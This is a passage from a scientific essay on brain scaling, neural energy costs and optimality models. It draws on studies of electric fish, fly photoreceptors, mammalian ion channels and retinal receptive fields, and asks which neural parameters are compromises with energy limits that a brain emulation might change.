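Barton and Harvey's comparison of primates with insectivores is weakened by the many other differences between the two groups besides neocortex size. Finding the same departure in several lineages that evolved the same ability separately is more informative. Schumacher, Carlson and Carr (2022), in *Convergent mosaic brain evolution is associated with the evolution of novel electrosensory systems*, did this with fish that generate electric fields, an ability that evolved independently in the African mormyroids, the South American gymnotiforms and some catfish. They used X-ray scans to measure seven brain regions in 32 species, including non-electric relatives.

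Brain size again accounted for most of the variation, 92 per cent of which fell on a single component. But all three electric lineages had a larger cerebellum for their brain size than the non-electric fish. A midbrain region called the torus semicircularis was also larger, especially in the African and South American fish, which have a second type of electroreceptor that responds to higher frequencies. The hindbrain was larger too in those two lineages. These results held whether the team compared each region with the whole brain or with the rest of the brain. The same regions enlarged each time, so the link with electric sensing is unlikely to be an accident of one lineage's history.

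The team also examined brain and body size in 870 species of ray-finned fish. They detected eight shifts in the relation between the two when they allowed slopes to differ between groups, but no well-supported shift when they forced all the fish to share one slope. A group with a shallow slope can have relatively large brains in its small species and relatively small brains in its large ones, so a model that can only raise or lower a group's line may average these opposite differences and miss the shift.

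The model with eight shifts fitted the data much better, although five of the shifts were in lineages with only one or two sampled species. Electric sensing was not consistently linked to a shift in overall brain size, since the mormyroids belong to a group with a steeper line but the South American electric fish stayed on the ancestral one.

### Three explanations for the same line

A shared developmental schedule could produce a tight scaling law, as Finlay and Darlington proposed, but so could at least two other processes.

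Connected brain regions may need to match in capacity. A larger retina is of little use if the neurons further along the visual pathway cannot handle the extra signals, so selection for better vision could enlarge the whole pathway. Montgomery and colleagues call this a functional constraint and think it is the main cause of the observed scaling. In mammals, the parts of the visual pathway evolve together, and so do the parts of the olfactory pathway. But the two pathways show no consistent relation to each other, which a single developmental schedule for the whole brain would not predict.

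The remaining explanation is correlated selection. Willemet (2020), in *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*, suggests that selection acts on the properties of individual regions, and that regions scale together mostly because the selection pressures on them tend to occur together. For example, a larger animal might benefit from both finer vision and better control of its limbs, even if neither system needed to match the other. Willemet also objects to the common use of "the concerted model" for the developmental explanation, because every explanation has to account for the concerted pattern. The weakness of the correlated selection explanation is that showing the pressures are correlated would require measuring them separately.

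Avin, Currie and Montgomery (2021), in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration*, used a simulation to test whether the cause of a concerted pattern can be inferred from the pattern itself. Each simulated brain had three components. One setting, developmental coupling, controlled how far mutations changed all the components together. Another, functional dependence, controlled how much the components relied on each other to work well. In each run, 100 individuals evolved for 100 generations, and the team then compared the largest component in each brain with the smallest. Strong developmental coupling kept the proportions even, as expected. Strong functional dependence also kept them fairly even when the team removed the coupling completely. The simulation is too simple to show which process is more common in nature, but it shows that a concerted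 pattern is not evidence of developmental coupling.

In further runs, populations with and without developmental coupling competed. When brain tissue carried a moderate penalty, the coupled population tended to win if the components depended heavily on each other, and the uncoupled population tended to win if they did not. So selection might favour developmental coupling itself. When the team limited total brain size, uneven brains became more common, because the penalty for enlarging every component at once was too high. If real brains behave this way, the proportions of their regions could be a compromise with a limit on total brain size.

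Researchers need more than the scaling line to tell the explanations apart. *Mosaic Evolution of Brainstem Motor Nuclei in Catarrhine Primates* (2011) describes a test on three clusters of neurons that control the muscles of the face, jaw and tongue. If the clusters share a developmental basis, their sizes should vary together across monkeys and apes. The sizes did vary together, but the relation disappeared once the researchers allowed for the size of the medulla, the part of the brainstem used for comparison. This rules out a special link among the three clusters, but not a developmental process that enlarges the whole medulla.

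Brain development can also differ between species on the same line. Ostriches, emus and cassowaries have about the brain size predicted by extending the line for birds such as chickens. Forcellati, Green and Watanabe (2024), in *Brain shapes of large-bodied, flightless ratites*, compared casts of the brain cavity from 46 of these large birds and 14 chickens of various ages. The two groups' brain shapes developed along different paths, and size alone did not account for the differences.

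The matching explanation has difficulties too. *Allocating structure to function* (Anderson and Finlay, 2014) describes experiments that gave an animal's midbrain far more input from the retina than usual. If connected regions adjusted their neuron numbers to each other during growth, more midbrain neurons should have survived, but no more survived than usual. Each neuron still responded to a normal-sized patch of the visual field, with more overlap between neighbouring patches. The visual system seems able to tolerate a mismatch in numbers, which makes it less likely that exact ratios are essential. A mismatch could still put a wild animal at a disadvantage that these experiments did not measure.

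### What a developmental cause leaves unexplained

Early supporters of the developmental explanation suggested that the large neocortex might have begun as a spandrel of overall brain growth, but Finlay later wrote with Anderson that finding a developmental mechanism "in no way eliminates the requirement" for an adaptive account of concerted scaling. Vertebrates have kept the same pattern of neuron production for some 450 to 500 million years. Because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, Anderson and Finlay consider it extremely implausible that a disadvantageous pattern would have lasted that long.

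This is a good argument that the pattern does no serious harm, but it does not show that every region has its best size. Selection could preserve a developmental schedule because it works well for the brain as a whole, or because changes early in development are dangerous, even if some regions end up larger or smaller than is ideal. The size of such a region would be a compromise with development, even though the schedule was an adaptation.

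### What a departure from the line shows

The superior colliculus, a visual region, is nearly 40 times smaller in the blind mole rat than its brain size predicts. The inferior colliculus, which processes sound, is several times larger than predicted in echolocating bats. A region can therefore change greatly in size without a matching change in the rest of the brain, so whatever links the sizes of regions is not an absolute limit.

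Differences in a region's volume are weaker evidence that selection changed the region directly. Anderson and Finlay argue that many of these differences may be consequences of behaviour or of changes in the sense organs, because neurons grow more branches when an animal uses them heavily. An enlarged region in an electric fish could have started that way. Lewitus adds that a correlation between a trait and a way of life does not by itself establish adaptation.

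Striking cases also attract more attention than null results. Anderson and Finlay cite a survey of ten auditory structures in 53 mammals, in which brain size almost entirely predicted the sizes of the structures. The three species with the most enlarged structures were the little brown bat, the beaver and the laboratory mouse, and only the bat is known for its hearing. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats* (2018) found no relation between social life and the relative size of any of 14 brain regions.

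The fitted line shows the usual size of a region, which may not be the best size. If energy is scarce for every species, that scarcity could lower the whole line. A species exactly on the line would then have a residual of zero despite being held back as much as the rest. Residuals can reveal a constraint only if it is stronger in some species than in others.

The migratory bats may be an example. They have a relatively small neocortex, and their brains are smaller for their body size than those of sedentary bats, with or without the correction for ancestry. Carrying and fuelling a brain on a long flight takes a lot of energy, so the small brain could be a compromise with the energy demands of migration. But sedentary bats might gain more from a large brain, perhaps because they cope with the changing seasons in one place. In the general formula, either a higher cost C or a lower benefit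 B would make the best brain smaller, and the comparison of species does not distinguish between them.

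## What can the scaling of single neurons across species show?

An emulation would represent individual neurons, so it would have no setting for the size of a brain region, which results from the number, size and spacing of its neurons. A detailed emulation would need values for quantities such as the density of ion channels in a cell's membrane, the speed at which the membrane voltage can change, and the voltage at which the cell fires. Physiologists have measured some of these in the same type of neuron in several species, and the allometric method works for them as it does for region sizes. Physiologists can sometimes also measure how well a single neuron performs, which corresponds to the benefit B in the general formula, and estimate how much energy it uses, which corresponds to the cost C.

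### Photoreceptors of four flies

Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, compared one class of light receptor in a blowfly, a fleshfly and two species of fruit fly. The blowfly and the fleshfly have larger eyes than the fruit flies, and presumably fly faster and manoeuvre better.

The team inserted a fine electrode into a receptor in the eye of a living fly. In very dim light, a receptor gives a separate small response to each photon. The team counted these responses to work out how many photons a brighter light delivered to that cell. They could then compare species at equal numbers of photons, removing the effect of differences in the eyes' optics.

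Next they made the light flicker at random around a steady level, and repeated each short sequence 50 times. The average response was the signal, and the departures from it on each repeat were the noise. If S(f) and N(f) are the power of the signal and of the noise at frequency f, the receptor transmits information at the rate

$$I = \int \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S(f)}{N(f)}\right) df$$

in bits per second. A receptor scores well if its signal is large compared with its noise and if it can follow fast flicker.

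In dim light, the four species transmitted at almost the same rate because the random arrival of photons limited all of them. The rates diverged as the light grew brighter and differed about fivefold in near-full daylight.

| Fly | Highest rate (bits per second) | Cells recorded | Energy per bit when all transmit at the same rate (*D. melanogaster* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Drosophila melanogaster* (fruit fly) | 197 | 26 | 1 |
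| *Drosophila virilis* (fruit fly) | 512 | 21 | about 3 |
| *Calliphora vicina* (blowfly) | 955 | 3 | about 10 |
| *Sarcophaga carnaria* (fleshfly) | 1,130 | 11 | about 10 |

Niven and colleagues estimated energy use from each cell's voltage and electrical resistance. Light opens channels that let sodium in, and a pump in the membrane uses one molecule of ATP to expel three sodium ions and bring in two potassium ions. The calculation gave 7 billion ATP molecules per second for a blowfly receptor in bright light. An independent estimate based on the retina's oxygen use was 6.5 billion.

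The fivefold gain in information came with a 25-fold rise in energy use. In a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, total energy use rose roughly as the 1.7 power of the highest information rate, so doubling the rate would multiply the energy by about 3.2. The energy a receptor uses to stay ready in complete darkness rose roughly as the 1.5 power of that rate and made up about a fifth of the energy used in daylight.

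Large, active flies might use more energy on everything, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence of a trade-off. The last column of the table is stronger evidence, because it shows that a blowfly receptor sending only as many bits as a fruit fly's still uses about ten times as much energy. Spare capacity therefore takes energy even when the fly does not use it.

The physics of the cell also explains why information should take a lot of energy. A receptor catches photons with microvilli, tiny projections of its membrane. More microvilli improve the signal-to-noise ratio, but they add membrane through which ions flow. To follow faster flicker, a receptor needs a higher potassium conductance, so the pump again has more ions to move. Crane flies, which fly slowly, have slow receptors with a low potassium conductance. In *D. melanogaster*, mutants without the Shaker potassium channel have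 leakier receptors that use more energy per bit. Niven and colleagues acknowledge that confirming this explanation still requires measuring microvilli, conductance, energy use and information together.

These findings make it plausible that the fruit fly's low information rate is a compromise with limited energy. Flies can also develop a receptor with five times the capacity, as the blowfly does, though in a larger eye. But the experiment measured benefit only in bits. A small, slow fly might gain little from more bits even if energy were unlimited, in which case its receptor could be close to the best design for its function.

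### How far to trust the exponent

As the team said, four species give only a rough exponent. Two of the four belong to one genus and the other two have similar rates, so the fit has fewer than four independent points. A fivefold gain for 25 times the energy corresponds to an exponent of 2, whereas at the fitted exponent of 1.7 the same gain would take only 15 times the energy. Only *D. melanogaster* had reached its maximum rate at the brightest light used, so the highest rates measured in the other three are probably below their true maximums.

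The exact value would matter to anyone using the result to predict what happens when energy becomes cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that benefit is proportional to the information rate I and that cost is proportional to I^a. The best rate is then

$$I^* \propto \lambda^{-1/(a-1)}$$

Halving the cost weight λ multiplies the best rate by 2 when a is 2, by 2.7 when a is 1.7, and by 4 when a is 1.5. The rate rises in each case, and the direction of the change is much better supported than its size.

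### Ion channels in ten mammals

In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) recorded from human and rat dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. The human dendrites were longer and had a lower density of ion channels, and their far ends were more electrically isolated from the rest of the cell. MIT News reported at the time that human and rat dendrites have the same number of channels, but that in humans they are spread over a greater length. On that account, the low density is a by-product of long dendrites.

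Two species were too few to tell whether larger neurons usually have a lower density of ion channels, so Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and colleagues compared ten mammals in a 2021 *Nature* paper. MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* lists them as Etruscan shrews, gerbils, mice, rats, guinea pigs, ferrets, rabbits, marmosets, macaques and humans. The team recorded from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in the fifth of its six layers. They measured two types of potassium channel and the HCN channel, which opens when the membrane voltage becomes more negative and lets through potassium and sodium.

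In the nine other species, larger neurons had a higher density of channels in their membranes. This surprised the team, because more channels mean more ions to pump. The pattern made more sense when they considered a whole block of cortex. If a neuron doubles in every dimension, its membrane area grows fourfold and its volume eightfold. A block of cortex filled with such neurons therefore contains half as much membrane, and channel density has to double to keep the number of channels in the block the same. The nine species followed this rule, so a given volume of shrew cortex, with many small neurons, has about as many of these channels as the same volume of rabbit cortex, with fewer large ones.

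*One Disorder, Two Brains*, a review of mouse models of epilepsy, puts the human conductance per volume of cortex at about a quarter of what the rule predicts. This shortfall weakens the by-product explanation, because large neurons in other species have extra channels to match their size. Stretching may still have lowered the density in human neurons, but it doesn't explain why they did not add channels as they grew.

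Harnett suggested that humans save energy by pumping fewer ions and use it for something else, such as more elaborate synapses or more frequent spikes. This is a hypothesis, since the team measured conductance and did not know where any saved energy might go. Besides conductance, energy use depends on how long channels stay open and how strongly ions are driven through them.

Even if the low density saves energy, it may not be a compromise. If scarce energy pushed the density down, the best density would be higher in an emulation without that scarcity. But *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) describes theoretical work in which electrically isolated dendrites act as separate processing units, so that one neuron can do several computations in parallel. If a low density contributes to useful isolation of this kind, raising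 it could make the neuron function less well, however much energy was available.

### When one property offsets another

A neuron with fewer channels can fire as well as one with more, because the channels can also behave differently. In *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* (2023), Wilbers, Metodieva and colleagues compared pyramidal neurons from layers 2 and 3 of human and mouse cortex. Per unit of membrane area, the human cells had 44 per cent of the sodium conductance and 72 per cent of the potassium conductance of the mouse cells. Yet the human cells kept their spikes sharper during sustained firing. After 200 spikes at 70 per second, spikes rose at about 75 per cent of their original speed in human cells and 56 per cent in mouse cells.

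The difference lies mainly in how sodium channels inactivate. Soon after opening, they stop conducting and cannot open again until they recover. Human channels recover faster, and about 81 per cent of them are ready to open at the resting voltage, compared with 63 per cent in the mouse. Allowing for this greater availability, the human cell has roughly 57 per cent as much usable sodium conductance as the mouse cell, rather than 44 per cent, which makes up only part of the shortfall. The faster recovery also helps when the cell fires repeatedly.

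The team used computer models to exchange one property at a time. Giving mouse sodium channels the human pattern of inactivation and recovery made the sodium current as steady as in human cells, but giving them the human pattern of activation did not. A model neuron with human channels could also time its spikes to an input fluctuating up to 73 times a second, compared with about 40 with mouse channels.

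These models also showed that channel density and channel behaviour have to match. With human channels at an unchanged density, the model's spikes became larger, although the first spikes of real human and mouse cells are about the same size. The team had to lower the density to reproduce the real spikes. Someone who saw only the low density in an emulated human neuron and raised it to the mouse's level would create a mismatch with the channels' behaviour.

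The same experiments complicate the idea that human neurons save energy. Because human sodium channels inactivate slowly, extra sodium enters while the spike is ending, and the cell has to use energy to pump it out. Wilbers and colleagues treat this extra energy use as a drawback of better timing. They suggest that precise timing might allow a network to use fewer neurons and so save energy overall, but they did not test this. Nobody has yet compared the energy saved by having fewer channels with the energy used to pump out the extra sodium in one type of human cell.

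Fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit their neighbours with very little delay, provide more direct evidence of compensation. Szegedi, Bakos and colleagues (2023), in *HCN channels at the cell soma ensure the rapid electrical reactivity*, found many HCN channels on the cell bodies of these neurons in humans and very few in mice. When they blocked the channels with a drug, the time constant of the human membrane, a measure of how slowly its voltage changes, rose from 7.9 to 11.4 milliseconds. In mouse cells it stayed at about 5.7. The delay between an input and the resulting spike grew by about 23 per cent in five of six human cells, but significantly in only one of four mouse cells. The human cell body leaks little current and would be slow without its HCN channels, which bring it closer to the mouse's speed.

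This result also limits any general claim that human neurons use channels sparingly. Human layer 5 neurons have unusually little HCN conductance for their size, but human fast-spiking cells have more of it at the cell body than those of mice. *Modeling Reveals Human-Rodent Differences in H-Current Kinetics Influencing Resonance* reports that the current through HCN channels in layer 5 is also distinctly slower in humans than in rodents.

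Human fast-spiking cells remain somewhat slower than those of mice even with their HCN channels, but a second difference may make up for that. *Adaptations of the axon initial segment in fast-spiking interneurons* (Bakos, Tiszlavicz and colleagues, 2025) compared 91 human cells with 94 mouse cells. The median firing threshold was −38.9 millivolts in the human cells and −32.5 in the mouse cells, so from the same starting voltage, a human cell needs a smaller voltage rise to fire. The team traced this difference to the axon initial segment, the stretch of axon where spikes begin. In mice it contains many Kv1.1 potassium channels, which oppose firing, but in humans it has few or none. The human segment was also about a fifth longer, though its length did not predict a cell's threshold. In simulations, a human-type segment lowered the threshold and shortened the delay before a spike.

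Bakos and colleagues interpret the low threshold as compensation for the slow cell body. Slower cells tended to have lower thresholds in both species, which supports this interpretation, though the correlation among human cells was weak (−0.27). The order of the changes is unknown, and the threshold may have fallen first, making a fast membrane less necessary. A slow membrane with a low threshold could also use less energy to respond quickly, since a fast membrane uses a lot of energy in flies, but neither study of the interneurons measured energy use.

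### What one exceptional species proves

The human exception is good evidence that the rule in the other nine mammals is not an absolute limit. Human layer 5 neurons are large but have few channels, so neither physics nor mammalian development makes a high density unavoidable. The exception is much weaker evidence about why the density fell. Humans are a single lineage, whereas the electric fish represent three separate ones, and humans differ from the other nine species in brain size, lifespan, diet and much else. Any of these differences could be the reason, and so could chance.

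The human tissue is another source of doubt, because the samples in the ten-mammal study came from people having surgery for epilepsy, and the disease or its treatment might have changed their ion channels. Other work makes this less worrying. Wilbers and colleagues found that spikes were equally stable in neurons from epilepsy and tumour patients. Szegedi and colleagues found that the electrical sign of HCN channels did not vary with the patient's diagnosis, or with age between 20 and 82. But both studies looked at other types of cell, and comparing patients cannot reveal an effect that all surgical tissue shares. Species also differ in the ages sampled, since Wilbers's patients were 21 to 70 years old and the mice were at most 74 days old.

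A species difference can also come from recording different kinds of cell. Mahon notes that layer 5 contains two main types of pyramidal neuron, which often differ more from each other than neurons differ between species. The ten-mammal study reduced this problem by comparing the type with a thick tuft of dendrites. That type is still hard to identify with certainty in human tissue, because researchers cannot trace where each cell's axon went. *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*, a review of work on surgical tissue, also reports great electrical variety within each layer of the human cortex.

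One group reported that the membranes of human neurons store about half as much charge per unit area as those of rodent neurons, which would help signals from distant dendrites reach the cell body. Later recordings from two cortical layers, including those in the 2018 comparison with rats, did not confirm the difference.

Measurements from closer relatives of humans would help most. The nearest in the ten-mammal study was the macaque, whose lineage separated from the human one more than 20 million years ago. The channel density could have fallen at any time since then, perhaps long before there were humans. Comparing humans with rodents alone can mislead. In the upper layers of the cortex, the voltage change that reveals HCN channels is 11 to 17 per cent in human pyramidal neurons, 12 to 15 per cent in macaques and mostly below 3 per cent in rodents. Without the macaque data, the larger change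 could wrongly suggest a trait unique to humans. MIT News reported that Harnett's team wanted to look for low channel densities in primates more closely related to humans. If chimpanzees have them too, the explanation cannot be anything that only humans evolved.

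## How does an optimality model tell a compromise from an optimum?

Comparing two species rarely shows how one constraint affects a neural parameter, because species usually differ in many ways. In an optimality model, a researcher can remove just that constraint and see whether the best value of the parameter changes. The result is less reliable if other parts of the model are inaccurate.

Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, sort models by the kind of problem they solve. A descriptive model summarises what happens, a mechanistic model explains how it happens, and a normative model, such as an optimality model, explains why it happens.

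### The procedure

Młynarski describes the method as a sequence of steps. With the costs and the environment listed separately, and the recalculation added at the end, the steps are:

1. State the objective, such as sending as much information as possible about an image.
2. Choose which parameters may vary, such as the probability of firing, and hold the others fixed.
3. State the costs and the environment, including the stimuli the neuron receives and the noise in its signals.
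4. Compute the parameter value that best meets the objective.
5. Compare this value with the one in the animal.
6. Remove one cost and compute the best value again.

A match at step 5 supports the model, although a model that omits a cost or has the wrong objective can sometimes match too. Step 6 has three possible results: the best value may move (a compromise), it may stay where it was (a functional optimum), or other values may become equally good.

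The choice of objective can change the result. Młynarski and Hermundstad (2018), in *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference*, give the example of an animal watching for a predator. At first it needs the visual details that distinguish fur from grass. Once it has found the predator, it needs to know the predator's location and speed, and the texture of the fur no longer matters. In their comparison, model neurons designed to reproduce every detail of the stimulus used more energy than those designed to infer the state of the environment.

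Suppose a real neuron stops signalling fine detail once a scene becomes familiar. If its objective is to reproduce the stimulus, this looks like a compromise, because the neuron would do better to signal everything if it had unlimited energy. If its objective is to infer what is in the scene, the extra detail would bring little benefit even with unlimited energy.

The result also depends on whether the modeller optimises the parameters of each neuron alone or those of a whole population together. Młynarski explains that neurons with the same objective and inputs can have different best values when optimised together, because each can signal what its neighbours miss. A value that looks poor for a single neuron may therefore be the best one for that neuron within the population.

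### How often should a neuron fire?

In 1969 Horace Barlow used the phrase "economy of impulses" for the tendency of successive stages of a nervous system to carry equivalent messages with less and less firing. Levy and Baxter (1996) argued in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* that we should judge a neural code by how much energy its firing uses as well as how much it can represent, and that the code able to represent the most is generally not the best by that standard.

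In the simplest version of their problem, time consists of short intervals. In each interval a neuron either fires, with probability p, or stays silent. Staying silent uses 1 unit of energy and firing uses r units. There is no noise, and what happens in one interval does not affect the next.

A rare event carries more information than a common one. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits when it happens, so a spike that occurs in one interval out of eight carries 3 bits. Averaging over spikes and silences gives the information per interval:

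$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

H is zero if the neuron always fires or never fires, because the receiver then learns nothing. It is highest at p = 0.5, where each interval carries 1 bit. The average energy per interval is

$$E(p) = (1-p) + rp = 1 + (r-1)p$$

The objective is to maximise H/E, the number of bits per unit of energy. Let β be the highest value this ratio can reach. At the maximum, a small increase in p must add information and energy in the ratio β, because otherwise a slightly different p would do better. The slope of H is log₂((1−p)/p) and the slope of E is r − 1, so

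$$\log_2\frac{1-p}{p} = \beta(r-1)$$

H is also equal to βE at the maximum. Rearranging the formula for H and substituting the last equation into it gives

$$H = -\log_2(1-p) + p\log_2\frac{1-p}{p} = -\log_2(1-p) + \beta(r-1)p$$

while βE = β + β(r−1)p. The last terms are the same, so −log₂(1−p) = β, which means that the probability of silence is 2^(−β). If x stands for this probability, the equation for the slopes becomes p = x · x^(r−1) = x^r. The neuron must either fire or stay silent, so the two probabilities add up to 1:

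$$p = x^r, \qquad x + x^r = 1$$

The probability of each signal is x raised to the power of its cost, so expensive signals should be rare. Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry, in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, derived the same rule for any number of signals with any costs. For a neuron with two signals, solving the equation numerically gives these values:

| Cost of firing, r | Best firing probability, p | Bits per interval | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy if p were 0.5 |
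|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

When a spike uses ten times as much energy as silence, a neuron sends the most information per unit of energy if it fires in about one interval out of six. At that rate, it sends a third less information than a neuron that fires half the time, but 43 per cent more per unit of energy. If an interval lasted 10 milliseconds, the three optimal probabilities would correspond to about 50, 16 and 3 spikes per second. The optimal probability never reaches zero, because a neuron that hardly ever fires still uses energy while sending almost no information.

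To apply step 6, the researcher sets r to 1, which removes the extra energy a spike uses, and the best firing probability rises to 0.5. In this model, a low firing rate is a compromise with the energy demand of spikes.

How far the rate would move depends on r, which is hard to measure. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that estimates vary from neuron to neuron, and that it is unclear whether the energy of a spike should include the energy used at synapses. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, a review, attributes the advantage of low rates to the energy used by spikes and especially by synapses, so leaving synapses out could make r much too small. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest treating the energy of a spike as adjustable and choosing the value that best fits each neuron, but this would make a match easier to obtain and therefore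 less convincing.

### What counts as removing the cost

Making a spike use as little energy as silence is different from reducing the energy used by both. If both use half as much energy, their ratio r stays the same, and so does the firing probability that gives the most bits per unit of energy. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of signals, with or without noise.

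They argue that bits per unit of energy is the right objective when an animal is exploring and has no urgent task. The animal needs a certain amount of information and can take its time, so the best information rate is the one that gathers that amount with the least energy. Halving every use of energy would halve the total at every rate, so the best rate would stay the same.

Balasubramanian and colleagues propose that in urgent situations, such as a cheetah chasing a gazelle, a sensory system should send as much information as it can within a limit on power. More plentiful energy then allows more spikes. The general formula, benefit minus a weighted penalty, also gives a higher rate in that case.

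The next table compares the three objectives for a neuron with r = 10. With a power limit of 2.48 units per interval and a cost weight λ of 0.26, all three have the same best probability at the original costs.

| Objective | Best p at the original costs | Best p with both costs halved | Best p as both costs approach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most bits per unit of energy | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
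| Most bits minus weighted energy | 0.165 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Most bits within the power limit | 0.165 | 0.44 | 0.5 |

A neuron that fires in a sixth of the intervals fits all three objectives equally well, so measuring its present rate cannot show which one applies. If energy were nearly free, the neuron's best rate would triple under two of the objectives and stay the same under the third. To tell which objective applies, the researcher also needs to know what the animal uses the information for.

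An emulation would probably change r as well as overall energy use. A simulator that did the same amount of computing for every neuron in every interval would have an r close to 1. A neuron whose only task was to send bits should then fire half the time under any of the three objectives, though few neurons are likely to have such a simple task.

Noise can also change which code is most efficient. Balasubramanian and colleagues considered six signals that require from 1 to 6 units of energy. Without noise, the most efficient code uses the lowest-energy signal about half the time, the next lowest about a quarter of the time, and so on. They then added enough noise that half of all signals arrived as a neighbouring one. In the most efficient code for this noisy channel, the lowest-energy signal arrived less often than the next lowest. A low-energy signal is of little use if the receiver confuses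 it with another. As the noise increased, the optimal probability of using some signals also fell suddenly to almost zero, so a small error in measuring noise could lead to a large error in the predicted code.

### Models without an energy term

Some successful optimality models leave out energy. Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, studied neurons in a fly's eye that receive signals from the photoreceptors and respond to contrast, which is how much brighter or darker a spot is than the average around it. Each neuron's voltage can vary only within a limited range. A neuron that is too sensitive reaches the end of its range for many different contrasts and cannot distinguish between them, while one that is not sensitive enough leaves most of the range unused.

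If noise is about the same at every voltage, the neuron sends the most information by using all its response levels equally often. The best response to a contrast c is then

$$R(c) = R_{\max}\,F(c)$$

where R_max is the size of the range and F(c) is the fraction of contrasts in the fly's surroundings that are lower than c. A contrast higher than 90 per cent of the others should produce a response 90 per cent of the way up the range. The curve is steepest at the most common contrasts, where the fly most often needs to tell similar values apart.

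Laughlin measured contrasts in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation to find F, then recorded the neurons' responses to sudden brightening and dimming. The responses lay close to the predicted curve. The prediction was demanding because the scenery alone determined the curve's shape, leaving nothing to adjust.

This model does not include energy, so it cannot show that the response curve is a functional optimum with respect to energy. The neuron's limited response range is also a constraint. If the range doubled, every response should double, but the curve would keep its shape. The size of the responses is therefore a compromise with the range, but the way the neuron divides the range among contrasts is not. Energy may be one reason the range is limited.

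Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints*, put both limits into one model. With plenty of energy and constant noise, the best curve is Laughlin's. If energy is scarce, the best curve bends downwards and the neuron uses large responses less often. The curve bends only when the neuron has less energy available than Laughlin's curve uses. If energy use is proportional to the size of the response, this threshold is on average half the energy that a constant maximum response would use. The fly neuron's close match to Laughlin's curve therefore suggests that scarce energy has had little effect on the neuron's curve.

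A bend is harder to interpret in a spiking neuron, because the number of spikes often varies more when the average rate is higher. Wang and colleagues found that if the variance of the spike count equals its average, the best curve with unlimited energy follows the square of F. The median natural contrast should then produce a quarter of the maximum rate, instead of the half given by Laughlin's rule. Someone who assumed constant noise could easily mistake this bend for a sign of scarce energy.

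Wang and colleagues also considered pairs of neurons that respond to the same stimulus, such as brightness. Both may respond more strongly as the light increases (two ON cells), or one may respond to increases and the other to decreases (a mixed pair of an ON cell and an OFF cell). Two ON cells need twice as much energy as a mixed pair to send the same information, but both arrangements can send equally much when energy is ample. Scarce energy may be one of the main reasons many retinas contain both ON and OFF cells. Removing the energy limit would remove the mixed pair's advantage without making another arrangement better, so rewiring the cells of an emulated retina that lacks this limit would not let them send more information.

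### Receptive fields from the ground to the sky

A prediction that holds under several conditions is less likely to be luck than a match to a single value. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* (Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test. The retinal recordings described earlier, in which the surrounds of cells differ between the lower and upper parts of the visual field, come from it.

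A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light to which it responds. The model cell adds up the light in a small patch of an image, giving each point a positive or negative weight. The objective is to minimize the cell's average response while keeping the overall strength of the weights fixed, so that the cell does not signal what can already be predicted from its surroundings. A penalty also discourages weights far from the centre of the field. The team computed the best weights for 50,000 patches from photographs of mouse habitats, at several noise levels.

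The signal-to-noise ratio in these scenes is lower near the ground than in the sky, which led to three predictions. From the ground to the sky, the surround should strengthen relative to the centre, and the centre should shrink. At the horizon, where brightness changes abruptly, the upper half of the surround should be stronger than the lower half.

The team tested the predictions on mouse retinas in a dish. They showed the retinas a flickering checkerboard, recorded the responses with a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active, and mapped 31,135 receptive fields from 11 retinas. All three predictions held. Cells with lopsided surrounds formed a streak across the retina, which the team calculated would lie along the horizon in a living mouse. The three properties varied much more with height than from side to side. The team sorted the cells into ten groups, and the properties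 changed in the same way in all of them.

A retina in a dish has no pupil and cannot adapt to light as well as usual, so the team also recorded from the endings of retinal cells in the brains of three awake mice. They found the same trends in about 10,000 receptive fields. The lopsided surrounds covered more of the visual field than in the dish, which suggests the team had not identified every mechanism behind the pattern.

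The predictions give the direction of each change but not its exact size, and Gupta and colleagues call them a first approximation. They can be tested further at dusk and dawn, when the difference between ground and sky is smaller and receptive fields should become more alike. Animals of dense forests may see no clear horizon, so they should have a less pronounced pattern. No one had recorded receptive fields across the retinas of forest mice, but in the species examined the light-sensitive proteins are evenly distributed, whereas in the laboratory mouse they change from the top of the retina to the bottom.

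Removing different constraints from this model leads to different conclusions. Without the penalty on distant weights, the best receptive field changes from a round centre with a surround to a set of stripes that responds to edges at a particular angle. The round shape is therefore a compromise with the penalty, which may represent the difficulty of making long connections across the retina. The team adopted the penalty because earlier work had shown that it gives realistic receptive fields, so the conclusion depends on whether that choice was justified.

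Energy is harder to remove from the model, because reducing activity is its objective. Without that objective, only the penalty on distance would remain, and the best field would shrink to a single point. The model therefore cannot show what a retinal cell should do if activity used no energy.

Reducing the noise in the model gives the cells that view the ground a smaller centre and a stronger surround, so their broad, shallow receptive fields are a compromise with noise. An emulation could leave out the noise that arises in the chemistry of the receptors and synapses, but not the noise in the light itself.

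## When does a good fit to an optimality model count as evidence?

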